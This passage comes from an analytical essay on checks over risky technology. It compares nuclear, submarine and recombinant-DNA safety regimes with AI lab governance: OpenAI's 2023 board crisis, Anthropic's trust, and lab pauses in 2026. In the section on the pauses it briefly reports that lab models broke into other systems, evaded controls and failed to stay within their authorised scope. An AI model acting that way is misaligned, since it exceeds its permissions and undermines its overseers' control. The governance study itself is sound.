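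The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. Philadelphia Electric then submitted a restart plan, and a panel convened by INPO condemned it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. INPO detected the problem and helped impose the consequences, but stopping the plant took more than two years and a government order. INPO's most famous success therefore relied on an outside regulator when stopping was most expensive.

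### How much credit INPO deserves

Nuclear plants improved a great deal after 1979. According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of seven.

No comparable group of American plants stayed outside INPO, so nobody can say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Much of what INPO promotes is also profitable. A reactor earns nothing during an unexpected shutdown, so owners have a commercial reason to want reliable equipment. INPO may therefore have had an easier task than a body that has to make companies give up revenue.

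INPO depends on the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but doesn't replace it. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, a 1991 report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found that INPO had no legal authority over its members and worked through peer pressure. Government inspectors had to read INPO's reports but couldn't take them away or use them as a basis for action. INPO says that if it learns of a violation a company has not reported to the NRC, it makes sure someone reports it.

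INPO argues that this secrecy lets staff speak frankly. But the GAO counted about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC skipped a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case involved wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants. The NRC issued about 180 notices in that time, so the public missed roughly one warning in 16. The operators who could fix the valves had been warned, so the missing notice reduced public knowledge more than safety, though it would also have made INPO's performance harder to judge.

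In March 2002 maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football that acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel. The GAO later called it the most serious safety issue at a commercial plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the owner delay a shutdown for inspection and, according to a statement at a U.S. House hearing, had rated every aspect of the plant's performance as fully satisfactory. INPO's inspections hadn't uncovered the corrosion either. INPO later blamed the plant's weak safety culture and made every other plant study the case.

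A second inspector adds less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. The NRC (1994) reviewed its own work at Davis-Besse and noted with satisfaction that its overall assessment was essentially the same as INPO's. It also explained that both looked only at a sample of the plant's activities. The review came eight years before the corrosion was discovered, so it doesn't prove that the two missed it for the same reason. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised both bodies for inspecting some plants with too little scepticism, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

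Even with these failures, INPO is the best evidence that a small club of insiders can enforce safety rules on its own members. The evidence comes with several conditions:

- A serious accident at one company would hurt all the others, through public opinion, regulation and the shared cost of damages.
- Members' plants are similar and stay in one place, so an inspector from one can judge another, and standards stay useful for years.
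- Members can open their plants to each other without giving away much. Many of them had little direct competition when INPO began, though some now compete for customers.
- An insurer makes it very expensive to leave.
- A government agency can order a plant to close, with or without INPO's agreement.

The oil spill commission wanted an institute like INPO for offshore drilling but doubted that a simple copy would work. Oil companies are more varied than nuclear operators, move between locations, keep adopting new technology and worry about revealing secrets to competitors. AI labs resemble oil companies in most of these respects, and their technology changes even faster. The labs may share some of the nuclear operators' fear of a common disaster, but that would meet only the first of the five conditions.

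The last condition may be the hardest to do without. The commission also described a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after the banks had failed to foresee the danger in their mortgage investments.

### Separate powers inside one navy

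The US Navy enforces safety on nuclear submarines with even narrower participation than INPO, involving no outside companies or public representatives. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After the USS *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board, the Navy created the SUBSAFE programme and divided authority among three groups. One manages a submarine's cost and schedule, another decides which designs are acceptable, and the third checks compliance. The managers can choose only among designs that the second group has approved.

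When the commission reported in 2011, the Navy had not lost any submarine certified under the programme. Submarines had also improved in other ways, so that record isn't entirely due to SUBSAFE. But the case suggests that the person who can refuse doesn't have to be an outsider, as long as her job doesn't depend on finishing the ship on time. The Navy could make this work partly because it doesn't sell submarines. At a company, all three groups would ultimately answer to someone who gains from the launch.

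### Scientists who stopped their own research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this "recombinant DNA" inside bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried the group most. These would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or added DNA from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce the moratorium, but no scientist is known to have broken it.

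About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to restart genetic engineering research. A few lawyers and some journalists also attended. The scientists agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976. An advisory committee of almost entirely scientists helped write them.

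Asilomar is one of the best examples of buy-in within a small group. The scientists were restricting themselves, they knew each other, and many of them had helped write the rule. But the moratorium covered only some experiments and lasted only a few months, so they didn't have to give up much to obey it. Berg pointed out in a 2008 *Nature* essay that most of the researchers in 1975 worked for public institutions and could speak without worrying about a company's interests. Scientists at an AI lab may have to consider their employer's commercial interests before they speak.

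After 1976, a laboratory that broke the genetic engineering guidelines could lose its NIH money, which gave the rules a force that agreement among scientists couldn't provide. The guidelines did not bind private companies, which didn't depend on that money. Rosenbacke and colleagues leave out the funder's role when they summarise the episode, saying only that scientists stopped, wrote the safety rules and then carried on.

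Critics objected that the scientists had left out everyone else. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that they were making public policy in private. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda so that they could agree on laboratory safety in a few days. The narrower agenda helped them act quickly, but it also let a group of biologists decide which questions counted as safety.

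### The citizens of Cambridge

The public got a say a year later in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky recombinant DNA work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci opposed it, and after two crowded hearings in the summer of 1976 the city council asked local universities to suspend such experiments. The city then appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. They included a nurse, a nun and a businessman. The board spent about four months questioning scientists on both sides.

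In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. It also wanted a city committee to oversee the work, and the council put the main recommendations into law the following month. Non-experts reached a moderate decision on a technical subject in less time than it took to build the laboratory. One case doesn't prove that they usually would, and this board had the unusual advantages of a specific issue, time to study it and rival experts to question.

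The effect on enforcement was at least as important, because the city's law applied to everyone who did this research in Cambridge, including private companies outside the NIH's authority. The residents wrote few new safety rules, but they could give existing ones legal force because the city already had power over what happened within its borders.

### A wider committee and looser rules

The federal government widened participation in 1978. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, enlarged the NIH's advisory committee to 25 members and added more people from outside the laboratory sciences, such as experts in law, ethics and public health. Local safety committees at research institutions also had to include members with no other connection to the institution.

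The same revision loosened the guidelines, and the NIH relaxed them several more times over the next few years. By then, experiments had suggested that the weakened laboratory bacteria were much safer than scientists had feared, and many researchers had been demanding looser rules for some time, so the changes shouldn't be blamed on the wider committee. The rules might have become even looser if the committee had stayed narrow. In 1981 some scientists proposed making them voluntary, but after hearing public objections the committee decided in 1982 to keep them compulsory.

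Known breaches are too few to show whether the wider committee improved compliance. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing a Harvard team to copy the gene for insulin and used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public learned of the breach that September from an article by the journalist Nicholas Wade in *Science*. The scientists' general support for the rules did not prevent a breach when they had a close competitor.

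In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Italy and Israel without his university's approval. He lost several grants and a senior post. The committee had become broader by then, and the penalty was much harsher, but experimenting on patients is also a much more serious breach than using the wrong carrier a few months early. In both cases, the NIH, rather than other biologists, threatened the scientist's funding.

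No one is known to have fallen ill because of recombinant DNA that escaped from a laboratory. If the original danger was small, this record is little evidence that the safety rules worked. AI labs can't assume that their risks will also turn out to be exaggerated.

### Fifty older ways to say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on a much larger set of examples, listing fifty older mechanisms that let someone refuse, check or delay a decision, from the Roman tribunes' veto to the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. They report that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others, which is why they want AI labs to start with voluntary publication. If they are right about this history, demanding that everyone take part from the start could delay a useful first step.

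Some of the examples fit well. Pope Sixtus V created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, without needing other churches to do the same. The New York clearing house, which the paper discusses separately, resembled an early INPO for banks because it examined its members when rumours spread and expelled those that failed. Government supervision took over later.

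Other examples on the list fit badly. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union set up the inspections of missile sites, which neither country would have accepted alone. The rule that obeying criminal orders is no defence came from the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which four victorious powers agreed in 1945. A committee of central banks and supervisors from many countries sets the capital ratios. Medical journals jointly required researchers to register trials in advance.

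Many of the remaining mechanisms began as laws, such as the American car recall law of 1966. A legislature could count as one party, but it has hundreds of members who represent different groups, and its law binds every carmaker at once. Such cases provide very little evidence about whether one company should act alone. The published coding records which of the paper's questions and proposals each mechanism illustrates, but not who started the mechanism, how many people agreed to it or whether anyone obeyed it, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

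The way the researchers chose their examples is a bigger problem. They picked mechanisms that illustrate principles they already supported, and ranked them by how well known they thought each one was. Well-known mechanisms are mostly ones that survived. Suppose 1,000 organisations each tried a new rule alone and 40 of the rules lasted, while 20 organisations each negotiated a rule with many others and 10 of those lasted. A list of the survivors would contain four times as many rules that began with one party, even though starting alone worked 4% of the time and negotiating worked half the time. Nobody knows the real success rates, because the list leaves out the failures.

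Rosenbacke and colleagues call their examples "purely illustrative" and say that they are not evidence that a mechanism from another field would work for AI. They also include some well-known failures, such as Enron's auditor, which signed off the company's accounts while earning millions from it. The list is a reasonable source of ideas and answers the claim that no safeguard can begin small, but it can't show that beginning small works better.

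The Accord is a useful test because it had many parties from the beginning. More than 30 companies signed within about a month of the collapse, which shows that broad agreements don't have to be slow. But the slow part of the negotiation took place before the disaster, when few people were paying attention. Unions and campaigners had drafted an earlier version, and two companies had agreed to it in 2012.

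Participation that starts narrow also doesn't necessarily widen later. The NIH committee became broader because a minister ordered it, and Cambridge could act because it had power over the land where Harvard wanted to build. Nobody has used similar power over INPO. More than 45 years after its founding, chief executives still run its board and the public can't read its reports on individual plants.

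## Boards, trusts and founders at AI labs

Several AI labs have legal structures intended to let someone other than investors decide when safety should come before profit. These powers may fail when someone tries to use them, so the legal documents alone aren't enough to judge the structures. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their right to dismiss the chief executive and lost control of the company within five days.

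### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money from investors and capped the profits they could receive. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Investors had no board seats, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members, and four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. The other three members came from outside it. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora, Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher.

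On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman in a video call and removed Brockman as chair. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but gave no examples. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, and told Microsoft only shortly before everyone else. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned the same day.

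On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, and had nothing to do with safety or finances. Investors began pressing for Altman's return.

Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

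By Monday morning more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed a letter to the board, and the number soon passed 700. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which they said had jobs for all of them, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They also accused the directors of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

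Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board. Former US treasury secretary Larry Summers joined the board, and D'Angelo stayed on it. The other three directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left.

### Why the board lost

The crisis seems to support the buy-in claim. Four people decided in secret and didn't show staff their evidence, so staff had little reason to accept the decision. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, but they kept it from staff. The directors also couldn't count on the people they had just appointed. Murati turned against them within three days, and Shear reportedly threatened to leave unless they showed him their grounds for the dismissal.

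Money may also explain why the dismissal was reversed. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Investors also stood to lose money, and Microsoft had the jobs and computers to make the employees' threat to leave believable. If money was the main cause, wider participation defeated the board because the people who forced their way into the decision had the most to gain from reversing it.

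The two explanations differ on whether staff would have accepted a dismissal that the board had prepared and explained properly. They would have if the problem was a lack of buy-in, but not if it was money. This can't be tested, but two details suggest that money wasn't the only motive. More than 90% of staff signed the letter, and some of them must have joined too recently to have many shares to sell. Sutskever knew what his shares were worth when he voted for the dismissal, and he changed sides only when the company seemed to be falling apart, so money alone doesn't explain his reversal well. Still, nobody knows how many people would have signed if Microsoft had not offered them an easy way to keep their careers and income.

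The two causes probably reinforced each other. People will sometimes accept a large financial loss for a good reason, but the directors asked staff to accept one without giving any reason. The directors' legal power also covered only who held office at OpenAI, and they couldn't make anyone work for the person they appointed. Nearly all the staff could leave at once for a rich partner, which made them an unofficial "veto player", in Tsebelis's term, that the board had overlooked.

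The conflict was not about a safety rule, however. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. Stokel-Walker reports that the review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the decision. This finding calls for some caution because the people who commissioned the review had replaced those who made the decision. But Lightcap and Shear had both said much the same during the crisis.

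Safety may still have mattered indirectly. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors were already unable to detect safety breaches while they still had the power to act on them. The law professors Fan and Nguyen attribute some of the friction on the board to the nonprofit's position above the company, a structure adopted because of worries about AI safety.

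A board that stopped a dangerous model might be more likely to succeed than OpenAI's board was when it removed the company's chief executive and best fundraiser in 2023. The company's engineers would have run the tests themselves, and some might agree with the decision. They would also have less to lose, since delaying one model threatens the company much less than that removal did.

### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

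In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of its business. According to notes on company structures by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the business would have become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose and the interests of those affected. The nonprofit would have received shares in exchange for its control and spent the proceeds on separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract investment.

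In a public letter of April 2025 called *Not For Private Gain*, AI researchers and experts in law and finance asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan. The signatories included three Nobel laureates, according to Weiss (2026). They had no power over OpenAI, but the attorneys general did because they supervise charities.

In May 2025 Altman told staff that the nonprofit would stay in control. According to Lawfare, he blamed the old structure on a lack of foresight, writing that in 2015 the founders had no detailed sense of how they would achieve their mission.

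OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025. Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the letter, counted 20 concessions that the attorneys general had obtained before agreeing not to object. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to the charity's mission but much better than the original plan. The campaign thought the most important concession was that the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security.

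This is one of the better examples from the AI industry supporting the enforcement claim. Critics supplied arguments, and the attorneys general used their power to stop the deal to win binding terms. It is uncertain how much the critics contributed, since the attorneys general would have examined the plan anyway, but OpenAI could have ignored the letter if the attorneys general had not been involved.

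Investors also gained from the restructuring. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that the new design leaves OpenAI freer to pursue profit. Under the old design, the nonprofit existed mainly to govern the company, and the caps on investors' profits reflected the idea that the business should serve the mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is more like the European foundations that control companies such as Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. It owns 26% of OpenAI, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, so its money for good causes depends partly on OpenAI's share price.

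OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee a new power. Stokel-Walker explains that the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had already let the board reverse a release decision, but OpenAI wrote that framework and can rewrite it more easily than it can go back on an agreement with a state official.

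Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If those directors approved a reckless release, the foundation could remove them from the company's board only if they voted, as foundation directors, to remove themselves. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but says of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

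Two people are partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

Altman still has the final say on releases unless the committee steps in, and it is not publicly known to have ever overruled him. If it did, a state official could insist that OpenAI respect its decision, an advantage the directors of 2023 didn't have. The committee would still depend on staff who own shares and could leave.

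### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it relies on a trust instead of a foundation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust's special class of shares pays no dividends and generally carries no other votes.

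Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use this share, and the majority decides. Four founders can therefore win any general shareholder vote, even if the other three and every outside investor disagree.

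The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve this arrangement. The company listed its shares on 19 November 2026, which let many more people own part of it. Their ordinary shares carry at most 49.9% of the general votes, so the listing gave them very little influence over the company's decisions.

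Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that some critics object to how little say this leaves public shareholders. That objection is fair from an investor's point of view, but limiting shareholders' say could be an advantage for safety, because many of them would probably want Anthropic to release profitable models sooner.

The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each held between 241 and 246 million ordinary shares at the end of September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, they have pledged 80% of their personal stakes to charity. The pledge reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the charities also receive more if the share price rises.

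The trust has no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out. If the trustees wanted to stop a model, they would first have to find out about it, then persuade the four directors they elect or replace them with people who agreed. Those four would have to outvote the other three. If Amodei refused to comply, the directors would have to dismiss him and hope that the staff stayed, which is the step at which OpenAI's board failed.

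A vacant seat can leave a trust without the board majority it has the right to elect. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by loops (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, names the company's directors in early October 2026. Three held seats elected by the trust and three held other seats. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so the trust had gone at least four months without its majority. Under the rules before the company's listing, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei would have decided if the board had split three against three.

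The trust itself was also incomplete. Kahn lists four trustees in October 2026:

- Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard

The fifth seat had been empty since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees who can hope for a senior job at the company have a reason not to antagonise its founders. Regulators have the same problem when their staff later work for the industry. Cuéllar's move doesn't prove that he was too friendly to Anthropic as a trustee.

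Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety research, although the prospectus lists it first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concludes that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

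Zvi also reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees receive special shares that carry votes only on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If he is right, a coalition much like the one that defeated OpenAI's board could overrule Anthropic's safety body. Employees who give their shares away may care less about the share price than OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but they too would probably side with founders they know over trustees they have rarely met.

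Outsiders could not check much of this before the listing. The trust can also block some major decisions, but in October Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed the trust's terms. loops found that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That gives the trustees a chance to act through their directors.

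The prospectus is less clear about ordinary releases. Frazier said he hadn't seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to The Standard (2026). Both hold seats elected by the trust. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies that a single shareholder controls.

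The founders' special share begins to expire when no more than two of them or their successors remain. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes the board slower to replace. Zvi expects the trust to run the company from then on, but expects the founders to stay in charge for as long as it matters.

### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has neither a foundation nor a trust. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, classes Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold Alphabet shares with ten votes each, which gave them slightly more than half of all votes in 2025.

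DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure before Google ended the talks. The founders may have been right that a powerful technology needed more oversight, but after the sale they could not force Google to accept it.

The February 2025 version of Google's safety framework assigns decisions about dangerous capabilities to internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council, which DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg led. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) Alphabet's management can overrule the council, and nobody outside the company has a veto. There is little public record of how the councils have used their authority, so nobody can compare them properly with the committees at OpenAI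 and Anthropic.

### Who slowed down and who loosened the rules

The labs' decisions in 2026 include several to hold back and an important one to loosen a rule. The last column shows who has the final say under each lab's own rules.

| Date | Lab | Decision | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate | Board, after consulting the trust |
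| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August | Chief executive |
| August | Anthropic | Stopped outside cyber tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Management |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training and some other uses of its most capable models | Chief executive |
| Late September | OpenAI | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Chief executive, unless the safety committee intervened |

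OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press reported OpenAI's September pause. At the end of that month, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company saying GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

No outsider had to agree to any of these decisions. The announcements attribute them to the companies as a whole, so it isn't clear whether Altman or Amodei acted on a committee's advice, or whether the trustees and foundation directors influenced the decisions beforehand. Someone inside clearly thought the benefits of holding back outweighed the drawbacks. This supports the argument that small groups can act quickly.

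The pauses followed incidents in which the labs' own models broke into other organisations' systems or evaded controls. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Business customers don't want a model like that, so the commercial and safety reasons for pausing partly overlapped. OpenAI could also sell an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, in the meantime, and Zvi soon expected GPT-6.2. The chemical companies in Responsible Care similarly improved where safety also saved them money.

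Anthropic can point to other examples of restraint. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. It also told investors that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators, and said it wanted to use its computers for research and safety priorities. Forgoing those generators probably cost it some revenue, but focusing on fewer products is also an ordinary business strategy.

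Anthropic originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, to stop developing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version instead requires more public reporting, including a roadmap for safety work and regular risk reports.

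Under the policy in force before the change, the chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy proposed amendments, the board approved them, and the company consulted the trust. The trust therefore could not veto an amendment itself. Directors whom the trust had chosen sat on the board but did not prevent the change. Tsebelis's model would predict this if those directors and the trustees agreed with the founders about competition.

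Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a careful lab that pauses alone may let less careful labs take the lead, in which case the pause makes the world no safer. Zvi finds the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic commits to accepting embedded evaluators (outside testers with lasting access inside the company) but says that slowing down has to involve the whole industry. This reasoning could be correct, but it also means that the promise no longer applies when people most need it, which is when several labs are close together and each is afraid of falling behind. Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is large enough for a pause to make sense.

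In February 2025, Google similarly removed from its published principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Like Anthropic, Google did not need outside agreement to withdraw its promise.

These decisions suggest that the number of people in charge doesn't determine whether a lab becomes stricter. Small groups stopped work within days when something had already gone wrong, but a small group also removed a rule that would have forced it to stop in the future. Anthropic paused in August after it had dropped the pledge, so it evidently didn't need the pledge to do so. A promise matters most when the people in charge would rather continue, and no case in the table clearly tested a promise in that situation.

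### AI Now's comparison of corporate structures

Lévesque's report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the technology industry, is the most direct attempt to find out whether these structures matter. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done. The structures differ between companies, and OpenAI's has changed from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company and then to a public benefit corporation. If structure mattered much, companies with stronger public commitments should have behaved differently.

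Lévesque concludes that all three labs, despite saying that AI is too important to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favour of their financial interests. In *Coming Soon*, her summary of the findings, she writes that these structures cannot withstand financial pressure, and that the prospect of selling shares to the public increases it. The main reason is that AI is expensive, and a lab that constantly needs more capital has to keep its investors happy, whatever the wording of its charter.

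Anthropic's finances fit this explanation only in part. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures that Zvi quotes. With that much money, it does not urgently need to please investors. But it has also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, and its cash would cover less than a third of that. If Anthropic paused a model for a year, it would lose revenue but still owe most of these payments, so the pressure to continue comes from suppliers' contracts as well as from shareholders.

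One reply to Lévesque is that three companies are too few to draw conclusions from. Counting each stage of OpenAI's history separately gives only five combinations of company and structure, and they come from different years with different technology and competition. For the same reason, the labs' defenders can't show that the trust or the foundation caused any of the restraint in 2026.

Lévesque's claim about financial interests is also hard to test. OpenAI gave up some revenue when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which looks like a counterexample. She could answer that the release might have led to lawsuits, angry customers or stricter laws, so shelving the model was more profitable in the long run. But if all restraint counts as serving a company's long-term interests, no evidence could contradict the claim. A fairer test would be a case where stopping clearly hurt the company even in the long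 run, but there may not have been one yet.

The report's timing limits what her comparison can show about Anthropic. It came out on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading, so the trust had no record of resisting public shareholders. OpenAI's committee had held its power to halt releases for only about a year.

A defender of public benefit corporations could add that Lévesque asks too much of them. The form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but rarely forces them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the different interests, and courts give directors wide discretion. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million.

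This change is significant for Anthropic because a 2% stake would be worth $30 billion at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion reported by The Standard. Since the listing, a charity or a group of worried citizens could buy enough shares to bring a case, although they would probably lose unless the directors had ignored the public purpose almost completely. People who might be harmed by a model but own no shares still can't sue on this basis. At OpenAI, the attorneys general can act for the public because a charity controls the company.

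This difference supports a narrower version of Lévesque's conclusion. A public purpose in a company's charter has little force if only insiders can invoke it. OpenAI changed its original plan when public officials with legal power objected, whereas no one had both a reason and the power to stop Anthropic's directors from dropping the pledge to pause.

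## Employees and outside evaluators as checks on AI labs

The directors of an AI lab get most of their information about it from its executives. Engineers see test results and system logs directly, and outside evaluators can see some of the same material if the lab gives them access. Both groups are therefore well placed to detect a breach of safety rules, but they have no formal vote on whether to stop it.

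### Staff petitions and open letters

Employees have had most success when many of them publicly opposed something their company could easily give up. In April 2018, more than 3,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. In June, Google decided not to renew the contract, which was a tiny part of its business, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. However, staff had no way to hold Google to these concessions, and it dropped the weapons promise in 2025.

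Another protest at Google ended an attempt to involve outsiders. On 26 March 2019 the company announced an ethics council of eight outside advisers, including Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. One member resigned, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

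This case complicates any general argument for wider participation, because one group of stakeholders shut out another. Google had chosen the members without consulting its staff, so a better process might have avoided the revolt. But removing James would have made the council less politically varied. Losing the council did little to weaken enforcement, since it could only advise and planned to meet just four times that year.

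In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account, but that secrecy agreements kept them quiet. They asked the labs to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff contact directors and regulators anonymously, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after internal channels have failed.

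Staff leaving OpenAI had to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, refused and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman said the company had removed the clauses on silence and stock options in May 2024. That was before the letter appeared, so press reports about the contracts probably did more than the letter to bring about the change.

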